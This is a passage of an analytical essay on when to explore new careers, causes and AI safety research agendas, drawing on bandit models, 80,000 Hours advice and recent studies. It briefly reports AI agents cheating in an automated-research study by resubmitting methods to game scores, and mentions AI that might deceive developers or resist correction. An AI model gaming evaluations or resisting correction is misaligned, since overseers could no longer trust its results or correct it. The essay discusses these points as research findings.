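Researchers may change direction because their old work is going badly, which would make the change look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events that pushed or drew researchers into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to struggling researchers, although people still chose how far to move. The study also compares individual papers, so its results are compatible with a researcher starting poorly in a new area and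 doing better work later. Both studies can be right if exploring sets researchers back at first and sometimes leads to a hot streak afterwards.

The penalty may be smaller for people who move before they have built a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications for PhDs at one large American university. About 38% of applicants wanted to enter a different field from that of their last degree. After adjusting for grades and other characteristics, an average-sized change of field was associated with a 0.8-percentage-point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15%. A 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grade point average had about the same effect.

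Students who changed field and enrolled also graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. They published about as much as other students and were no more likely to produce exceptionally successful work. Xiang and colleagues caution that they cannot show changing field caused the slower graduation, since students who change field may also be less committed to finishing a degree.

Other evidence from science gives less support to exploring early. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) reports that the most productive scientists switch topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers, but more later. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation went with 25.7% more citations per paper, and that the benefit was smaller for experienced researchers.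 These correlations do not prove that switching harms young scientists, who may switch because their first topic is going badly. But they suggest that "explore when young" may apply better to choosing a field than to the first years of work inside one.

Staying put has greater drawbacks when a field is changing quickly. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and took over the field after 2012. They scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their old ones, from 0 to 100. From 2013, a score ten points higher went with about 0.3 more papers a year at two leading conferences, but also with a citation rank about two percentile points lower. Before 2013, persistence had no clear relation to citations. This is also only a correlation,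 but it fits the rule for restless bandits that people should explore more when old evidence goes out of date quickly.

### Exits that close and losses that last

Some careers are hard to re-enter. 80,000 Hours' main example is academia, where few people who leave after a PhD later get a permanent post, though returning is easier in some subjects, such as computer science and economics. The break-even calculation assumes that someone who explores and finds nothing better can return to their old path without loss. If they can return only to something 90% as good, the limit in the example with 40 years left falls from 6.7 years to 4.3. At 75%, exploring isn't worthwhile for any length of time.

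Someone already on such a path can therefore stay for the chance of great success and leave once that looks unlikely. This reverses the usual advice to try the unusual job first. It also conflicts with 80,000 Hours' rule that people who are undecided about quitting should quit, which relies partly on Levitt's coin-toss study. The average result in that study is weak evidence for a postdoctoral researcher, who may never get the job back after leaving.

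Trying something new can also do lasting harm. 80,000 Hours recommends having a backup plan and enough money and support to survive a failed experiment. It also warns about "fragile fields", where a careless newcomer can set back everyone's work, for example by running a badly judged public campaign that might turn officials against the cause. The newcomer can change jobs, but the people still working on the cause have to deal with the damage, so too many people would take such risks if they looked only at the best outcomes.

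In *How much career exploration is enough?*, Bye offers a way to decide when to stop exploring without estimating the value of every path. Each week, a person writes down how likely they are to choose each option, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They commit once the numbers have barely changed for several weeks and they expect no important new information soon. About once a year, they check whether they have learned anything that could change the decision.

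Bye's rule bases the length of the search on the evidence, which works better than a fixed trial period in the bandit models. The yearly review also lets the person correct a mistake. The rule works best when information arrives quickly, as it does from conversations and short projects. In a job that takes a year to judge, the weekly numbers may stay the same because the person has learned nothing yet. The numbers can also be stable when a good option is missing from the list. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for missing options with an occasional "wildcard", such as living in a different culture or working in an unfamiliar sector.

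### If little time remains

Some people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a few years. If they are right, a graduate who plans to explore for eight years may finish too late to influence what happens. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed this problem with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in May 2026. He described three scenarios:

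- AI systems begin doing AI research by themselves within a couple of years. This speeds up progress and leads to AI that can do almost any computer-based job by about 2028–2030.
- Shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated AI research until the early 2030s.
- Current methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress slows for perhaps several decades.

Todd said forecasters he trusted gave about a 10% chance that AI research would be automated during 2026. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

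Todd argued that the longer someone has, the more they gain from building career capital and exploring. One reason to plan for the shortest scenario is that the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's help would matter more. But a student who has just started college might not graduate in time to help in that scenario, while after ten years in government they might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much. Todd therefore advised younger people to plan for somewhat longer scenarios, and said established people can concentrate on the shortest one because they have less to gain from further preparation.

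Strictly, the best year to aim for is when the product of a person's ability and the value of each contribution is highest. Todd described it as the point where rising ability crosses falling value. If the value of a contribution falls by 15% a year, a person should keep preparing while their growth in ability more than offsets that loss, and start when it only just does.

Suppose a student can either start AI safety research now or spend years building skills first. Starting now achieves 5 units of good if AI timelines are short and 2 if they are longer. Building skills first achieves nothing if timelines are short and 50 units if they are longer. If both cases are equally likely, starting now is worth 3.5 units on average and building skills first is worth 25. Starting now is better only if the student is more than about 91% confident that timelines are short.

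That threshold depends heavily on the invented payoff of 50. If preparing achieves 20 in the longer scenario, the student needs only 78% confidence to sprint, and if it achieves 10, only 62%. The example is a good argument against acting on the most likely scenario alone, but it doesn't show that any particular student should stay in school.

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in early 2023 that personal fit matters more than AI timelines in deciding whether to do a PhD. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive more than six years later and a 9% chance that it already existed by the question's definition. If work done after its arrival is worthless, a six-year delay leaves 41/91, or 45%, of a career's expected value. A PhD that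 makes someone slightly more than twice as effective would still be worth it.

Lawsen also pointed out that a PhD is rarely just a delay. Students produce research, some jobs require the degree, and people who skip it often spend their first years learning anyway. Students also differ greatly in how well they suit a PhD, and supervisors differ in how much they help.

One reader objected that even if fit matters a lot, shorter timelines should still raise the level of fit needed to justify a PhD. Another argued that early work is worth more than late work, because the field is growing and some research has to happen in sequence. This reader estimated that the growth makes field-building work 10–20% more valuable for each year earlier it is done. If the same holds for research, the PhD in Lawsen's example would have to make someone four to seven times as effective, instead of twice, to be worthwhile.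 Lawsen replied that a PhD replaces a person's most junior years of work and does not delay every later year, and that work done closer to the arrival of advanced AI can draw on a clearer picture of it. He added that it is easier to leave a PhD early than to enter one late.

Lawsen's own method makes timelines matter more as they shorten. If a student thinks there is a 20% chance that their work will still matter when they graduate, the degree has to make them five times as effective to be worth it, before counting the extra value of early work. Fit can still decide between two PhDs, or between a PhD and a job the student would do badly. But a student with such short timelines should start by checking whether they can get the job without the degree.

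People can also explore in smaller steps. Todd recommends a few weeks of reading and an introductory course, conversations with people at organisations where they might work, and a project to show employers. Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, has written a three-month plan for getting into AI safety. That is well within the eight-month limit for someone with four years left and a 20% chance of finding a path twice as good.

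## How far does the reasoning carry over to causes and AI safety research?

In a 2017 talk, *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that donors should often choose the cause with less evidence behind it, although they usually prefer the one with more. If two options have the same expected value, the one with less evidence deserves more investment, because there is more to learn about it.

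Her argument rests on resilience, her term for how little a person expects an estimate to move when new evidence arrives. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should give it a 50% chance of landing heads, and so should someone who has watched it land heads half the time in a million flips. Five heads in a row would hardly change the second person's estimate, but they would raise the first person's to 86% if every bias had seemed equally likely at first. This is also why an untried arm has a higher Gittins index than a well-tested one with the same average.

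Askell's main example has two diseases that doctors cannot tell apart and three drugs that cost $100 each. Drugs A and B each add ten years of life for one disease and nothing for the other, so either gives a patient five years on average. Drug C has been through only one trial. The doctor thinks it is equally likely to add two years or ten, whichever disease the patient has, and prescribes it because the average is six.

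A $5,000 trial would show whether C adds ten years or two. The doctor would still use C if it adds ten, but would go back to A or B if it adds two, gaining three years for each later patient. The trial therefore adds 1.5 expected years per later patient. The same $5,000 would buy 50 treatments with C, which would add 300 expected years, so the trial makes up for this loss after 300 ÷ 1.5 = 200 patients. The published transcript gives 2,000, which is ten times too many. Another trial of A or B would have almost no value, because its result would barely change the estimate.

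The trial has value only if it is accurate enough and someone acts on the result. If there is a one-in-four chance that doctors would change what they prescribe, it needs 800 later patients to be worth running. A trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time adds only 0.7 years per patient and needs about 430 later patients. One that is right 62.5% of the time or less has no value, because even after a bad result, C would look at least as good as the alternatives.

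Real trials also cost far more than $5,000. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, put the cost of a well-run randomised trial at tens of millions of dollars, which makes sense only for donors who might then spend hundreds of millions. Askell made the modest recommendation that donors explicitly count the value of information when they compare options. She also noted that they can "evade" by spending elsewhere or waiting.

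### How much to spend on finding better causes

The commenter who estimated the cost of trials also suggested spending 90% of a budget on the best known cause and 10% on others chosen at random. Someone replied that the share for other causes should grow with uncertainty, and that 10% may be too little when a cause's plausible cost-effectiveness spans more than a factor of ten. The break-even formula for careers supports the reply. A 10% chance of finding a cause twice as good justifies spending at most 9% of a budget on the search, but the limit rises to 47% if the cause would be ten times as good.

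Choosing at random is wasteful, however. In the standard bandit, a player who always explores 10% of the time has regret that grows in proportion to the number of pulls, because the player keeps pulling clearly worse arms. Permanently setting aside a share for exploring makes more sense if causes change, for example when other donors arrive or a government changes its policy.

In a report written in 2022 and published in 2025, one forum member estimated that effective altruism spent 9–12% of its resources on comparing causes, and argued that it should spend more, mainly because a few projects probably do vastly more good than the rest. For a donor choosing among several equally promising and unrelated projects for improving the long-term future, the member recommended giving equal shares of effort to evaluating each project and to carrying out the best one. With nine projects, 90% of the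 effort would go to evaluation.

The author gave that claim a 40% chance of being true, and a 25% chance of being true mainly for the reason given. They also said the claim unrealistically assumes that evaluation would identify the best project. On publication, they said they no longer necessarily endorsed some of the conclusions.

Comparing causes is also harder than comparing slot machines, which all pay out in the same currency. A donor can choose between two campaigns for chickens without knowing how much a chicken's suffering matters relative to a person's. To compare either campaign with a malaria charity, the donor has to estimate that ratio, and if plausible estimates run from 0.01 to 0.9, the campaign's value relative to the charity can vary by a factor of 90. Further trials of the campaigns would not narrow that range.

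This may be why researchers in effective altruism mostly stay within one cause. A 2025 estimate for a group of the movement's organisations put 89% of their prioritisation work within single causes, 9% in comparing whole causes and 2% in comparing projects across causes. These are shares of prioritisation work alone, so comparing causes would take up much less of the movement's total resources than the 2022 report estimated.

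Early estimates of a new cause's cost-effectiveness also tend to be too high. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research estimated that lobbying for policies to reduce salt consumption was about 100 times as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. One donor to those charities felt like a "sucker", but a reply compared such estimates to early results in drug development, where many promising compounds later fail in human trials. Anyone who screens many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate is likely to pick one whose estimate is too high, so a small test should usually come between a desk study and a large commitment.

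Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a search along these lines. The grant-maker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, looks for problems that are important, neglected and open to progress. Its staff begin with a shallow investigation based on interviews and background reading. If a cause looks promising, they review the literature in depth and sometimes make exploratory grants. If they find enough good opportunities, they hire a leader, start a fund and commit to it for several years. They review the fund periodically and can expand it or wind it down.

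Coefficient Giving argues that its multi-year commitment attracts better staff, more ambitious plans from grantees and money from other donors. The bandit model leaves out these benefits, because a slot machine pays the same whether or not the player promises to come back. Coefficient Giving has also learned to give somewhat less weight to how solvable a problem looks, since a field that seems hopeless in its second year may look promising by its fifth. Funders who drop a cause after a short, disappointing trial would miss such cases.

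In 2025, 80,000 Hours made a larger commitment by deciding to concentrate its new work on AI. Its staff thought that AI able to match people at most tasks might arrive by about 2030, and that helping people prepare for it was the best use of their time. They kept their older advice on other problems online, but critics worried that newcomers would lose a place to learn about many causes. Specialising is easier to defend for one organisation than for a whole movement, but only if other organisations keep exploring. Each organisation has a reason to leave the exploring to others.

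### Breadth and concentration in AI safety

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many disagree about what the central difficulty is, and so about which research agendas are worth pursuing.

AE Studio, a software company that moved into alignment research, argued for taking "many shots on goal". Its ten proposals included copying the mechanisms behind human empathy, using brain–computer interfaces to make researchers more capable, and lobbying governments to fund alignment. The argument for breadth is that if each of 100 neglected approaches independently has a 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is above 99%.

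The result depends heavily on the assumption that the approaches succeed or fail independently, which AE Studio made for simplicity. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that all the approaches share a fatal flaw, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance of being crucial. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is crucial falls to 43%, and adding more approaches can't raise it above 50%. So ten variations on one idea are less likely to include a crucial approach than ten unrelated ideas.

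Researchers must also recognise the crucial approach when they have found it, whereas a gambler sees the payoff after every pull. If a test passes every good approach and 5% of bad ones, an approach that had a 1% chance of being good before the test has only about a one-in-six chance after passing it. In alignment, the decisive test may come too late to try another approach. A method can work on today's models but fail on a system capable enough to deceive its developers or resist correction.

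Two other differences favour breadth. A field can pursue many agendas at once, while the gambler has to pull one arm at a time. Researchers also learn about other agendas by working on one, so a failed agenda can still be useful. The Gittins index cannot account for this because it assumes that pulling one arm reveals nothing about the rest.

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, doubted every existing proposal but thought most had clarified some part of the problem. Because each angle yields less new evidence over time, he wanted researchers who think differently, rather than ten copies of the best one. A reply agreed that variety was good but warned that pursuing it for its own sake might lead researchers to abandon careful reasoning for odd ideas.

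Shimi tested whether a training programme could produce such variety. Refine, a three-month paid fellowship, aimed to create researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed more training.

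Shimi blamed the programme's design. He had advertised mainly in effective altruist and rationalist circles, so the applicants were too alike, and he thought the selection and teaching could both have been better targeted. The participants did learn a lot about alignment and wrote about 25 posts. The result is weak evidence about whether the goal is achievable, because even if each participant had a one in ten chance of succeeding, a group of five would produce no successes 59% of the time.

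The main argument for concentration is that researchers may converge on an approach because it is good. Their agreement is stronger evidence for the approach if they reached it separately than if they copied each other or followed the same funders. Concentration also gives a field shared tools and experienced staff, and work on current models trains people in skills they may need for later ones.

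How concentrated the field is depends on what counts as alignment. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post by two people who work on AI safety, says almost nobody is working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. It lists as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals and probably a new organisation called Sequent. It says most other people in AI safety test models for dangerous abilities, assess risks, design controls or work on policy.

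One reply to *PSA* counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work, because it included research on the honesty, oversight and inner workings of current systems. Its author expected many of the lessons to carry over to more powerful AI, but agreed that much more investment had gone into incremental improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of ability. The field is building on its best option if those lessons carry over, but otherwise it has neglected the agendas it will need most.

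### Research that takes years

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, observed that alignment researchers do not "stack". A team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer tends to start in a new direction. He guessed that assistants and support staff could make a leading researcher about twice as fast. In his simplest model, every agenda takes 30 years of work to succeed, so starting more of them would not bring a solution sooner.

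Several readers objected to the fixed 30 years. One suggested that an agenda might succeed at any time, with 30 years as the average. The expected wait for the first success among n agendas is then 30/n years, the same as if the researchers had stacked perfectly. Another agreed that breadth helps but thought each agenda would need some minimum time. The table shows what these views imply for the chance of a success within five years. It assumes that once any minimum has passed, an agenda is equally likely to succeed in each remaining year of work.

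| Time an agenda needs | One agenda | Ten independent agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 0% | 0% |
| At least 4 years, 30 on average | 4% | 32% |
| No minimum, 30 on average | 15% | 81% |

Even these figures assume that every agenda would eventually succeed. Another reader thought most agendas lead nowhere. If each has only a 10% chance of being workable, the 81% falls to 14%. Adding researchers then helps mainly by making it more likely that someone is pursuing a workable agenda.

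Short timelines therefore weaken the case for some kinds of exploration more than others. Ten people can run ten quick projects at once, but they can't finish a line of research in one year if each step takes a year and depends on the last. Shimi came to doubt Refine's goal partly for this reason. Training people to find new agendas leaves the hardest questions to the next generation, which he thought might be right if there were plenty of time. A field that is unsure about timelines should keep some slow research going, because it would still be useful if timelines are long, as in the later of Todd's scenarios.

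Funding and career pressures can push researchers away from slow work, however long AI timelines are. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes a month-long seminar in 2026 for 30 people to think about the foundations of alignment. Its organisers argue that newcomers who must show results within months have to accept an existing way of framing the problem. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but at first the participants didn't believe this and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

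### Does AI make exploring cheaper?

AI has already made it much easier to try ideas when success is simple to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

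The leading method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases, including on a separate test the agents did not know about. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, while the researchers were paid $150.

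The contest was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down one idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably benefited from luck, though the ability to make that many attempts is also the agents' main advantage. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the agents' methods into families and found no correlation between how widely the agents explored and how well they scored. Variety stayed flat or fell slightly while scores rose. When a problem is well defined and feedback takes an hour, refining a decent idea may work as well as looking for a different one. Relying on a single measure was a mistake, however, because training methods that the agents tuned to one test did not reliably work on others. The researchers also detected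 and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including cases where agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

AI is much less useful so far for choosing which agenda to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. AI models were then tested on 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed clearly and the researchers felt confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

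With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. Human judgement is also an unreliable standard, since Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% afterwards on the choices they felt strongly about. Nobody yet knows whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have led to better research.

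In Askell's drug example, a test that was right 60% of the time would have been worthless, though the accuracy needed depends on the stakes. A field that relied on such judgements to choose its agendas would gain little from having thousands of easily produced proposals. Where results come quickly, it could still use AI to run small experiments and choose agendas based on the results. Money and people may then shift towards problems with good tests, just as March warned that organisations drift towards whatever brings results soonest. The AFFINE organisers expect AI to keep improving fastest at well-specified problems, which would leave people to work out which problems to specify.
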